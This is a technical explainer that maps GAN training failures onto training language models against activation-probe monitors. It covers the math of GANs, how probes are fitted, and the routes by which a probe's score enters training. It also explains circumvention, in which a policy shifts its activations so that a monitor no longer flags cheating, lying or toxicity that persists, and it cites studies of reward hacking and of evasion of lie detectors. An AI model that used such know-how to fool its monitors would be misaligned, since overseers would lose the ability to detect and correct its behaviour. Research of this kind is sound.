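# What GAN failure modes predict about training language models against activation monitors

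## How a GAN works and how an activation monitor enters training

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator produces samples, such as images of faces. The discriminator estimates which items in a mix of those samples and real data are real. Each round of training updates the discriminator to make fewer mistakes, then updates the generator to produce samples that the discriminator is more likely to judge real. The method dates from 2014, and researchers have closely studied its handful of recurring failure modes.

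As a language model reads and writes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A small classifier can often use these to detect whether a reply is harmful or dishonest, or whether the model is cheating on a coding test. Developers use such classifiers as monitors. Since 2024, and mostly since 2025, researchers have also trained models against them, penalizing outputs that the monitor scores badly. This sets the model against a classifier, much as a GAN sets its generator against its discriminator. The worry is circumvention, in which the monitor's score improves while the unwanted behaviour persists. GAN failures are much better understood than this newer kind of training, so it would be useful if they predicted its results.

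### The adversarial game

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. The generator $G$ takes a vector of random numbers $z$, the noise, and returns a sample $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes a sample $x$ and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that $x$ came from the real data. Both networks train on the same objective, with opposite aims:

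$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. The left-hand average is high when $D$ assigns probabilities near 1 to real data, and the right-hand average is high when $D$ assigns probabilities near 0 to generated samples. Suppose $D$ gives a real image 0.9 and a generated one 0.2. The objective is then $\log 0.9 + \log 0.8 \approx -0.33$. If the generator improves until the same discriminator gives its image 0.7, the objective drops to $\log 0.9 + \log 0.3 \approx -1.31$. One network's gain is the other's loss, so this is a zero-sum game. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) also calls it a "minimax" game because it involves minimisation in an outer loop and maximisation in an inner one.

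If the generated samples follow exactly the same distribution as the data, the best discriminator answers $\tfrac12$ everywhere, and the objective equals $-\log 4 \approx -1.39$. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the generator's unique best outcome, assuming $G$ and $D$ can be any functions. Training a real network adjusts a finite set of weights, and the tutorial points out that the convergence results do not carry over to that case.

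In principle, one would train the discriminator to its optimum after every change to the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues rejected this because it would take too much computation and would overfit on a finite dataset. They alternated between the two networks instead. In each round, the training program draws a small batch of noise vectors and an equal number of real examples, then adjusts the discriminator's weights along the gradient to increase the objective. It does this $k$ times, with $k = 1$ in the original experiments. Then it draws fresh noise and adjusts the generator's weights to decrease the objective. The gradient for this step passes backwards through the discriminator, from the output of $D$ to the pixels of the sample, and then from the pixels to the weights of $G$. The discriminator therefore provides a direction in which to change each pixel as well as a score for the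 sample. Goodfellow and colleagues also recommended that the generator maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead of minimising $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$, because this has the same fixed point and gives a stronger gradient while the samples are still poor.

Four failures are common in GAN training. In mode collapse, the generator covers only a small part of the variety in the data. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (Cohen and Giryes, 2022) reproduces an example in which a network meant to draw all ten digits draws only sixes. In discriminator overfitting, the discriminator memorises its finite set of real examples and becomes unreliable on new ones. In non-convergence, the weights of the two networks keep shifting in response to each other and never settle. With vanishing gradients, the discriminator separates real from generated samples so well that almost no gradient reaches the generator. *From GAN to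 WGAN* (Weng, 2019) describes a dilemma in which the generator gets inaccurate feedback from a bad discriminator and almost none from a very good one.

### Activations, probes and AUROC

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector $h$ for each token, called the activation, which typically has thousands of entries. A probe is a small classifier that takes $h$ as input. An activation monitor is a probe or similar detector used to watch for unwanted behaviour.

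The simplest kind is a linear probe, a weighted sum plus a constant:

$$z(h) = w^\top h + b$$

A positive score indicates the property, such as harmfulness. The weights $w$ pick out one direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far $h$ lies along it. A nonlinear probe transforms the activation first. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), the transformation is $\phi(h) = \text{ReLU}(Eh + e)$, a single layer that sets negative values to zero, which lets the boundary between the two classes bend. The paper also tests sets of 16 probes at one model layer, where a set flags a token if any of its probes does.

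Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, fitted their probes in a fairly typical way. They had a small model, Gemma-3-1B, reply to toxic internet comments, and averaged each layer's activations over the tokens of each reply. A separate text classifier scored each reply for toxicity, and replies that scored 0.5 or more became positive examples. They fitted each probe to 500 examples with logistic regression, which picks the $w$ and $b$ that make the observed labels most probable. They kept the layer where the probe worked best and set the decision threshold on another 50 replies. Because the labels came from the text classifier, the probe can at best reproduce that classifier's judgments.

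The choice of labels matters more once the probe becomes part of training. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a probe for reward hacking, which means earning reward by a route the designers did not intend. Their coding model could pass by fixing its program or by tampering with the tests. They labeled an attempted shortcut as positive even when it failed, reasoning that training should discourage the attempt. They also replaced the average over all tokens with the mean of the eight highest token scores, so that a short stretch of cheating in a long program would still raise the overall score.

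There are alternatives to logistic regression. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) often uses a difference of means, which is the average activation on examples with the concept minus the average on examples without it. This difference tracks how activations change with the concept, whereas a fitted probe may have a different direction because that direction separates the classes better.

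The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which many papers shorten to AUC. It is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Jiang and colleagues write it as a count over pairs, with a tie worth one half. For example, three harmful replies with scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and four harmless ones with scores 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 make twelve pairs. The harmful replies at 0.9 and 0.6 each outrank all four harmless ones, for 8 points. The harmful reply at 0.4 ranks below the harmless one at 0.5, ties with the one at 0.4 and outranks the other two, for 2.5 points. The total is 10.5 out of 12, an AUROC of 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the probe ranks negative examples above positive ones more often than the reverse.

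AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked. If training lowered all seven scores by 0.6, the AUROC would stay at 0.875, but a monitor with a threshold of 0.45 would no longer flag any of them. A monitor in use needs such a threshold. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) sets it so that the monitor flags 5% of the clean validation examples.

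### Two ways to lower the score

Training against a monitor adds a term to whatever the model was already learning. Fel and colleagues write the general form as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{R}(\theta) + \lambda\,\omega(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of the policy, the language model in training. $\mathcal{R}$ is the task loss, $\omega$ measures how much of the unwanted concept the monitor finds, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Their $\omega$ adds up a cost for every token. With a single cost per output it reads

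$$\omega(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[c_\theta(y)]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the policy produces output $y$, and $c_\theta(y)$ is the cost that follows from the probe's score on $y$. The weights appear twice in this formula, once in the probability of the output and once in the cost, because the probe may read activations that those same weights produce. The product rule therefore splits the gradient in two:

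$$\nabla_\theta\,\omega = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[c_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]}_{\text{sampling term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, c_\theta(y)\big]}_{\text{score term}}$$

The sampling term makes outputs with high penalties rarer. The score term lowers the penalty that the monitor assigns to outputs without changing the outputs. For example, if a policy cheats on 60% of tasks, and the monitor assigns a penalty of 1 to each cheating output and 0 to each honest one, then $\omega = 0.6$. Training reaches the same loss whether it lowers $\omega$ to 0.2 by cutting the rate of cheating to 20%, or by keeping the rate at 60% and shifting the activations until each cheating output gets a penalty of only 1/3.

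The score term may still be useful, because activations also determine what the model writes next. Differentiating the score is meant to move the activations away from "harmful" so that the model writes something else, but the term itself doesn't require the text to change.

The score term vanishes if the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, because the score of a given text then no longer depends on $\theta$. It also vanishes if the probe reads the policy itself but the training program does not differentiate the score. In the second case, however, Fel and colleagues note that the policy's activations still change from one update to the next, and the scores change with them.

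### The routes into training

Training can differentiate through a probe's score, use it as a reward, or use it to label pairs of replies. In each case, designers also choose whether to freeze the probe or refit it as the policy changes, and which model's activations it reads.

Differentiation, which trains with gradients through the monitor, is the method closest to a GAN. Wehner and Fritz trained on 10,000 toxic comments with the ordinary next-token loss plus the probe's toxicity probability, weighted by $\lambda = 1$. The probe was frozen and read the policy's activations. The text was also fixed, so the gradient had only the score term. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the policy writes its own completions, and each token adds $\max(0, 1 + z(h))$ to the loss. A token with a score $z(h)$ of 0.5 adds 1.5, and a token with a score at or below $-1$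 adds nothing. Fel and colleagues describe this method as using both terms of the gradient. The loss as written seems to use only the score term, because backpropagation cannot pass through the discrete choice of a token.

The probe in that work again reads the policy's activations, under three regimes. It stays frozen, continues training from its current weights for some steps after each model update, or is replaced by a new probe after each update. Refitting the harmfulness probe reuses the same 750 harmful and 750 benign completions, with activations recomputed by the current policy.

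When the score serves as a reward, the usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The policy writes several replies to one prompt, and each reply receives a reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the reply's advantage. Training makes replies with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. If two of four programs pass their tests, for rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If one of the passing programs passed by deleting a test, and the monitor's penalty lowers its reward by 0.8, the rewards become 1, 0.2, 0 and 0, and the advantages become about +1.70, −0.24, −0.73 and −0.73. The cheating program's advantage is now negative, so training makes it less probable even though it passed.

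A KL penalty usually accompanies the reward. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

The divergence is zero when the policy $\pi_\theta$ agrees with the reference model $\pi_0$ everywhere. Training maximises the policy's reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference. The penalty compares only output probabilities, so the activations that produce them can still change. Methods that differentiate the monitor's score also use such a penalty. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* swaps the two distributions in the formula and applies the penalty to harmless instruction-following exchanges to protect the model's general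 abilities.

Designs on the reward route differ mostly in what the probe reads. Jiang and colleagues fitted their probe on previously collected coding sessions and applied it to the activations the policy computes as it writes code, so the probe needs no extra pass through the model. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a model to catch its own factual errors. When a probe flags a doubtful claim, the policy chooses to maintain, retract or correct it, and further probes grade the retraction or correction. During training, these grading probes read the frozen base model rather than the policy, so the score term is absent. Fel and colleagues tried probing for harmfulness in a frozen copy of the initial policy and in the current policy, where they refitted the direction after every update. In an earlier paper, *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos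 and Freedman (2024) probed the reward model, which grades replies during training, for signs that it was favouring flattery, and subtracted the result from the reward.

The remaining route is preference learning, where the data consist of pairs of replies to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on such pairs without a separate reward model. Its loss, averaged over the pairs, is

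$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right)$$

where $y^+$ is the chosen reply, $y^-$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the policy raises the probability of the chosen reply, relative to the reference model, by more than that of the rejected reply. The policy writes nothing new during this training, so it can learn only from replies already in the dataset.

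Wehner and Fritz built their preference data by sampling five replies from the base model for each of 10,000 prompts, then labelling the reply with the lowest probe score as chosen and the one with the highest as rejected. The probe was frozen and was applied only to the base model, before training began. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, gave a lie detector to a simulated human labeller who prefers a lie when the detector misses it. An undetected lie scored 2 points, a truthful reply 1 and a detected lie −1, so the labeller had about a 73% chance of preferring an undetected lie to a truthful reply. The detector was a linear probe on the original model, fitted on 5% of the data. They used the resulting labels for DPO, and also to train a reward model for GRPO. In the GRPO runs, the policy explores new replies, but the detector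 affects their rewards only through the reward model.

### Matching the parts

Some methods train language models with a GAN-style discriminator. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), a language model trains with GRPO while a discriminator learns to tell its answers from human ones. The discriminator's score counts towards the reward only when an answer also passes an automatic check. The discriminator trains alone for the first 20 steps, and it keeps seeing old samples alongside new ones to prevent forgetting, a precaution drawn from experience with adversarial training. This setup is a GAN whose generator receives a reward instead of a gradient. Training against an activation monitor differs more from a GAN, though most of a GAN's parts still have a counterpart.

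| GAN | Training against an activation monitor | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Policy | The policy is already a capable model when the contest starts |
| Noise | Prompt, plus chance in the choice of tokens | Preference pairs fix the replies in advance |
| Generated sample | Activations (gradient through the monitor) or text (score as reward) | A discriminator sees only the finished sample |
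| Discriminator | Probe | A probe is tiny next to the policy |
| Real data | Examples without the unwanted property | Examples with the property need not come from the current policy |
| Discriminator update | Refitting the probe | A frozen probe skips this step |
| Gradient through the discriminator | Gradient through the monitor | Rewards and preference labels carry no such gradient |
| No counterpart in the minimax objective | Task loss and KL penalty | Both limit how far the policy moves to satisfy the probe |
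| Discriminator answers ½ everywhere | Probe falls to an AUROC of 0.5 | Success for a GAN, possible circumvention for a monitor |

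## Mathematical results on the four GAN failures

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that GAN training converges if both networks have enough capacity, the discriminator reaches its optimum after every change to the generator, and each update moves the generated distribution directly. Practical training meets none of these conditions. Later papers show what can go wrong as a result, mostly with examples small enough to solve by hand.

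### Vanishing gradients

Suppose the generator is fixed. At a point $x$, let $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ be the density of the real data and $p_g(x)$ the density of the generated samples. The point contributes

$$p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_g(x)\log(1 - D(x))$$

to the objective. If $D$ can be any function, its value at one point places no limit on its value at another, so we can maximise each contribution separately. Setting the derivative with respect to $D(x)$ to zero gives the optimal discriminator:

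$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

If some kind of image is three times as common in the data as among the generated samples, the optimal discriminator gives it 0.75. Goodfellow and colleagues substituted $D^*$ back into the objective, which leaves a function of the generator alone:

$$C(G) = -\log 4 + 2\,\text{JSD}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_g)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence, JSD, compares each distribution with their average $m = \tfrac12(p_{\text{data}} + p_g)$:

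$$\text{JSD}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_g) = \tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, m) + \tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(p_g \,\|\, m)$$

It is zero when the distributions are equal and at most $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. So with an optimal discriminator, the generator minimises a measure of how far its samples are from the data.

When the two distributions do not overlap, the JSD is constant and gives the generator no gradient. At every real point $p_g$ is zero, so $m$ is half of $p_{\text{data}}$ and the ratio $p_{\text{data}}/m$ is 2. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the real data gives $D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, m) = \log 2$. The same argument applies to the generated points, so the JSD is also $\log 2$. The objective is then $-\log 4 + 2\log 2 = 0$, the highest value it can take, because the discriminator gives 1 to all real data and 0 to all generated samples. This calculation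 does not depend on the distance between the two sets of points, so static and near-perfect faces both give $\log 2$, as long as neither coincides with real data.

Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, argued that this is the normal situation. A generator that turns 100 noise values into a 64 × 64 colour image can produce only a set of images with at most 100 dimensions, while the space of all such images has 12,288. They proved this limit for networks built from linear layers and the usual nonlinearities. They also cited evidence that real images concentrate near a low-dimensional surface. Two such surfaces, like two threads in a room, will generally miss each other or cross in a negligibly small set.

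Their theorem assumes that each distribution lies on a closed surface with fewer dimensions than the surrounding space, and is spread over that surface with no positive probability at any single point. It also assumes that the two surfaces do not "perfectly align", which a small random shift ensures with probability 1. Under these assumptions, there is a perfect discriminator whose gradient is zero at almost every point of both surfaces.

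A trained discriminator $D$ only approximates this perfect one. Suppose it comes within $\epsilon$ of $D^*$, in a measure that counts errors in slope as well as in value. Let $M$ bound how strongly the samples respond to the generator's weights (the root mean square of that response). Arjovsky and Bottou showed that

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G_\theta(z)))]\big\| < M\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}$$

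where $\theta$ is the generator's weights. An error of 0.1 allows a gradient of up to $0.11M$, and an error of 0.001 allows only about $0.001M$. They also checked this on an image GAN. They froze the generator at several stages of training and trained a new discriminator from scratch, which sometimes reached perfect accuracy in under 50 iterations. In what they call the best case, the generator's gradient shrank by five orders of magnitude over 4,000 iterations.

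The alternative generator loss that Goodfellow and colleagues recommended, $-\log D(G(z))$, differs from $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$ in how it treats samples that the discriminator confidently rejects. Write $D = \sigma(a)$, with $\sigma$ as in the DPO loss and $a$ the logit, the discriminator's raw score. The derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial a}\log(1-\sigma(a)) = -D, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial a}\big[-\log \sigma(a)\big] = -(1-D)$$

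Both are negative, so minimising either loss pushes the logit up, but the strength of the push is very different.

| $D$ for a generated sample | Logit $a$ | Push from $\log(1-D)$, the saturating loss | Push from $-\log D$, the non-saturating loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −6.91 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 0.1 | −2.20 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

When the discriminator outputs 0.001 for a sample, the non-saturating loss gives the generator a gradient 999 times as large as the saturating loss does. The saturating loss gives its largest gradients on samples that already pass for real, and almost none on the samples that need to change.

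To reach the generator, however, the gradient must also pass from the logit to the sample. If the logit is flat around the sample, the gradient there is zero, even if it was 0.999 at the logit. The non-saturating gradient is proportional to $\nabla_x D / D$. Near a perfect discriminator, the numerator and denominator both approach zero on generated samples, so their ratio depends mostly on the discriminator's errors. Arjovsky and Bottou observed that this gradient grew larger and noisier as they trained the discriminator. They also proved that if the errors in value and in slope are independent random noise, each component of the gradient follows a Cauchy distribution, which has no finite variance. They concede that independence is too strong an assumption. Their noise model also lets $D$ fall below zero, where its logarithm is undefined, so the theorem is more useful as an illustration of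 the instability than as a prediction of its size.

The Wasserstein loss replaces the JSD with a measure that depends on how far apart the distributions are. The Wasserstein distance $W$ is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) gives an example with two parallel line segments. The data are spread evenly along a vertical segment at horizontal position 0, and the generator produces an identical segment at position $\theta$. For every $\theta$ other than 0, the JSD is $\log 2$, while $W = |\theta|$. Moving the generated segment from 1 to 0.5 therefore halves $W$ but leaves the JSD unchanged.

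Finding the cheapest way to move the probability is intractable, but an equivalent formula looks much like a GAN:

$$W = \max_{f}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_g}[f(x)]$$

The maximum is taken over all functions $f$ that are 1-Lipschitz, which means that the values of $f$ at any two points differ by no more than the distance between them. A network called the critic serves as $f$ and returns an unbounded score instead of a probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) works through the smallest case, with all the data at 0 and all generated samples at $t > 0$. The critic $f(x) = -x$ attains the maximum by giving the data a score of 0 and the samples a score of $-t$, for a difference of $t$. This critic has a constant slope between the samples and the data, whereas an ordinary discriminator can be flat around each and change abruptly in between.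 Arjovsky and colleagues therefore advise training the critic to its optimum, even though training the discriminator that far ruins the gradient in an ordinary GAN.

"Wasserstein GAN" proved that the Wasserstein distance $W$ is continuous in the generator's weights if the generator's output is. $W$ also has a gradient almost everywhere under a mild regularity condition that ordinary feedforward networks satisfy. The guarantee applies to a critic that attains the maximum over all 1-Lipschitz functions, and no practical critic does. To enforce the Lipschitz limit, the original method forces every critic weight into a small range after each update, which the paper calls "a clearly terrible way" to do it. If the range is too small, vanishing gradients can return inside a critic with many layers.

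As another remedy, Arjovsky and Bottou proposed adding random noise to both real and generated samples before passing them to the discriminator. The noise spreads each distribution over the full space, so the two overlap and the JSD again varies with the distance between them.

### Mode collapse

Mode collapse can arise from the opposite imbalance, in which the discriminator stays fixed while the generator trains. The generator then maximises the average of some increasing function of $D(G(z))$. An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so the best generator sends every noise vector to the point with the highest score, or to any of the points that tie for it.

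The margin can be small. Suppose a discriminator gives 0.52 to handwritten sixes and 0.50 to every other digit. A generator that draws all ten digits equally often averages 0.502, and one that draws only sixes averages 0.52. The loss has no term for variety, because the discriminator scores one sample at a time. The argument holds if the generator can map all its noise to one point and reaches its optimum before the discriminator changes. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues called this "the Helvetica scenario" and advised against training the generator too much between discriminator updates.

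The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* explains mode collapse by the order in which the minimum and maximum are taken. In $\min_G \max_D$, the discriminator responds to each candidate generator, and the best generator matches the data. In $\max_D \min_G$, the generator responds to a given discriminator, so it collapses. Alternating gradient updates do not clearly favour either order.

In an example with two modes, half of the real data is at A and half at B, and the generator produces A with probability $q$. The optimal discriminator is $D^*(A) = 0.5/(0.5+q)$ and $D^*(B) = 0.5/(1.5-q)$. Suppose the two networks take turns training, each to its optimum, starting from a slightly unbalanced generator.

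| Round | Generator's share of A | $D^*(A)$ | $D^*(B)$ | Generator's best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.56 | Only B |
| 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.33 | Only A |
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.00 | Only B |

The generator drops mode A in the first round and then switches between the modes forever. An even split is an equilibrium, but nothing keeps the generator there, because with $D = \tfrac12$ everywhere, every value of $q$ gives the generator the same score.

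By contrast, a generator whose loss accounts for the discriminator's response minimizes the function $C(G)$ above, which equals −0.95 at full collapse and −1.39 at an even split. Descending $C(G)$ leads to the even split. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) approximates $C(G)$ with a loss computed a limited number of discriminator steps ahead.

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that the cycling also happens when the parameters are continuous, rather than a choice between two points, and the generator could match the data exactly. Their real data sit at three evenly spaced points on a circle, each with probability ⅓. The generator has three movable points and produces each equally often. The discriminator also has three movable points, and it gives a sample a high score if the sample lies close to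 them. All three generator points start on the same real point.

The discriminator gains ⅓ by placing one of its points on a real point that the generator has left empty. On the occupied point, it would gain ⅓ from the real data and lose 1 to the generated samples, for a total of −⅔. It therefore places all three of its points on the two empty positions. One of these positions must get at least two points, which gives it the higher score. The generator's best response is to move all three of its points there, and the next round repeats this from the new position. Arora and colleagues proved that in every round the generator's points are all close to one real point, and it is a different one from the round before.

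Like the Wasserstein loss, this example uses differences of average scores, so it bears on a disagreement about that loss. Arjovsky and colleagues wrote that training the critic to its optimum makes mode collapse impossible, because collapse comes from optimising the generator against a fixed discriminator. *From Approximation to Emergence* says that the Wasserstein loss does not remove mode collapse. In the circle example, the discriminator is optimal within its class in every round, but the generator still collapses because it then optimises fully against that discriminator. An optimal critic seems to help only if the generator also moves just a little between the critic's updates.

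The non-saturating loss adds a cause of its own. Arjovsky and Bottou showed that, with an optimal discriminator, its gradient is the gradient of

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_g \,\|\, p_{\text{data}}) - 2\,\text{JSD}(p_g \,\|\, p_{\text{data}})$$

The proof assumes that both distributions have densities, so it does not cover the case where they lie on thin surfaces that make a perfect discriminator possible. The JSD term has a minus sign, so it pushes the distributions apart, which the paper says seems like a fault. The KL divergence here averages over generated samples, so it severely penalises samples that look unreal and barely penalises missing modes. If the data have two equal modes and the generator covers only one, the divergence is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If the generator covers both but 1% of its samples fall where real data never occur, the divergence is infinite. Ordinary maximum-likelihood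 training reverses the two distributions, which makes the divergence infinite for the missing mode and about 0.01 for the stray samples.

### Non-convergence

Cycling does not require either network to train to its optimum. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, showed this with a GAN that has one parameter on each side. All the real data sit at 0, and the generator puts all its samples at $\theta$. The discriminator gives a point $x$ the score $\psi x$, so its only parameter is the slope $\psi$. In their notation, a high score marks a sample as generated, the reverse of the convention above. The objective is

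$$L(\theta, \psi) = f(\psi\theta) + f(0)$$

The generator minimises this and the discriminator maximises it. Setting $f(t) = -\log(1 + e^{-t})$ gives the original GAN loss, and $f(t) = t$ gives a Wasserstein-type loss without a limit on the discriminator's slope. The only equilibrium is $\theta = \psi = 0$, where the generator matches the data and the discriminator is flat.

Take $f(t) = t$. The derivative of $L$ is $\psi$ with respect to $\theta$, and $\theta$ with respect to $\psi$. If both networks update at the same moment with step size $h$, then

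$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - h\psi, \qquad \psi_{\text{new}} = \psi + h\theta$$

If training starts at $\theta = 1$, $\psi = 0$ with $h = 0.1$, the next three positions are (1, 0.1), (0.99, 0.2) and (0.97, 0.299). While the generator is to the right of the data, the discriminator's slope keeps increasing, which pushes the generator left. The generator reaches the correct answer after about 16 steps, but the slope is then about 1.08 and pushes it past. The generator doesn't start back until the slope becomes negative, and a full turn takes about 63 steps.

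Squaring the two updates and adding them cancels the cross terms:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}^2 + \psi_{\text{new}}^2 = (1 + h^2)(\theta^2 + \psi^2)$$

The distance from equilibrium therefore grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1.01} \approx 1.005$ at every step. After 100 steps it has grown by a factor of $1.01^{50} \approx 1.64$. Smaller steps slow the growth but don't stop it. With $h = 0.01$, it takes 1,000 steps to turn through about the same angle, and the distance grows by about 5%.

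The growth rate of the distance depends on the loss and the update schedule. Near equilibrium, the distance grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + h^2 f'(0)^2}$ per step. The original GAN loss has $f'(0) = \tfrac12$, so the distance grows by a factor of about 1.13 in 100 steps instead of 1.64. If the networks take turns instead of updating together, the outward drift disappears for moderate step sizes, and Mescheder and colleagues observed stable cycles around the equilibrium. They also proved that $\theta^2 + \psi^2$ stays constant in the limit of infinitely small steps. The rotation therefore comes from the game itself, and simultaneous updates turn it into an outward spiral. The non-saturating loss converges in that limit, but the distance shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ is training time, so getting ten times closer takes a hundred times as long.

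The source of the problem is that nothing rewards the discriminator for becoming flat. Once the generator sits exactly on the data, every slope earns the same objective. A gradient penalty supplies the missing incentive. It subtracts $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$ from the discriminator's objective, and the discriminator's update becomes

$$\psi_{\text{new}} = \psi + h(\theta - \gamma\psi)$$

The extra term pulls the slope towards zero, much as friction slows a pendulum. To measure the effect, Mescheder and colleagues calculated the eigenvalues of the dynamics at equilibrium:

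$$\lambda = -\frac{\gamma}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4} - f'(0)^2}$$

A negative real part means the distance shrinks, and an imaginary part means the parameters rotate. The distances in the table come from running the simultaneous updates for 100 steps from $\theta = 1$, $\psi = 0$, with $f(t) = t$ and $h = 0.1$.

| Penalty $\gamma$ | Eigenvalues | Distance from equilibrium after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
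| 0 | $\pm i$ | 1.64 |
| 1 | $-0.5 \pm 0.87i$ | 0.008 |
| 2 | $-1$ (twice) | 0.0004 |
| 10 | $-0.10$ and $-9.90$ | 0.37 |

The rotation disappears at $\gamma = 2|f'(0)|$, which is 2 here. Increasing the penalty further slows convergence. At $\gamma = 10$ the discriminator stays so flat that the generator gets only a small gradient, and more than a third of the original distance remains.

Adding noise to the samples can also damp the rotation, but only if the loss is curved at zero. The original GAN loss is curved there, and noise with a variance of 2 removes the rotation entirely. Under the linear loss $f(t) = t$, the eigenvalues stay at $\pm i$ even with noise.

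The Wasserstein GAN, which prevents vanishing gradients, fails on this example. The critic's slope is limited to between −1 and 1, and its best value jumps from one limit to the other as the generator crosses the data. A fixed number of critic updates per generator update is not enough to follow that jump. A popular variant with its own gradient penalty also fails, because the penalty pulls the slope towards a fixed nonzero size instead of towards zero. Mescheder and colleagues note that this variant has nonetheless worked well in practice and leave the explanation to future research.

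The two-parameter example may not generalise to all GANs. It breaks the conditions of the original convergence proof, since the discriminator never reaches an optimum. Under the original loss, no best slope exists unless $\theta = 0$, because a steeper one always does better. The example also relies on data concentrated at a point. Mescheder and colleagues cite a proof by Nagarajan and Kolter that, under suitable assumptions, an ordinary GAN converges near equilibrium if the data and the samples spread smoothly through the whole space. Images probably do not spread this way, for the reasons that Arjovsky and Bottou gave.

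For larger networks, Mescheder and colleagues proved that penalising the discriminator's gradient, on either real or generated samples, makes training converge. The proof assumes that the generator can reproduce the data exactly, that the discriminator can detect any small departure from it, that the step size is small, and that training starts close to the equilibrium. The proof does not show that training from a random start gets that close.

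### Discriminator overfitting

All of these results treat the averages in the objective as exact. In practice, the discriminator is trained on a finite sample of real data, and Arora and colleagues studied how reliable its output is in that case. They found one problem for small discriminators and another for large ones.

Take a discriminator with $p$ adjustable parameters. Arora and colleagues replace the logarithm in the GAN objective with a general function $\phi$ and define the distance between two distributions as the best score that any discriminator of this kind can achieve in telling them apart, minus the score for answering ½ everywhere. They then consider a generator that has stored $m$ examples from the true distribution and returns one of them at random each time. If

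$$m \ge \frac{c\,p\,\Delta^2 \log(L L_\phi\, p/\epsilon)}{\epsilon^2}$$

then, with probability at least $1 - e^{-p}$, no discriminator of this kind can beat guessing by more than $\epsilon$. Here $c$ is a universal constant, $\Delta$ bounds the size of $\phi$, $L_\phi$ bounds its slope, and $L$ bounds how fast the discriminator's output changes with its parameters. The plain logarithm is unbounded and does not qualify, but a version that levels off near zero does, and so does the Wasserstein choice $\phi(t) = t$.

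In the proof, the average score that any one discriminator gives to $m$ stored examples is close to its true average, and the chance of a large error falls exponentially with $m$. The $p$ parameters have infinitely many possible settings, but a finite grid of settings comes close to all of them, and the logarithm of the grid's size is roughly proportional to $p$. Once $m$ is large enough that the chances of a large error add up to a small total over the grid, the average over the stored examples is probably close to the true average for every discriminator on the grid, and therefore, with slightly more error, for every discriminator between grid points.

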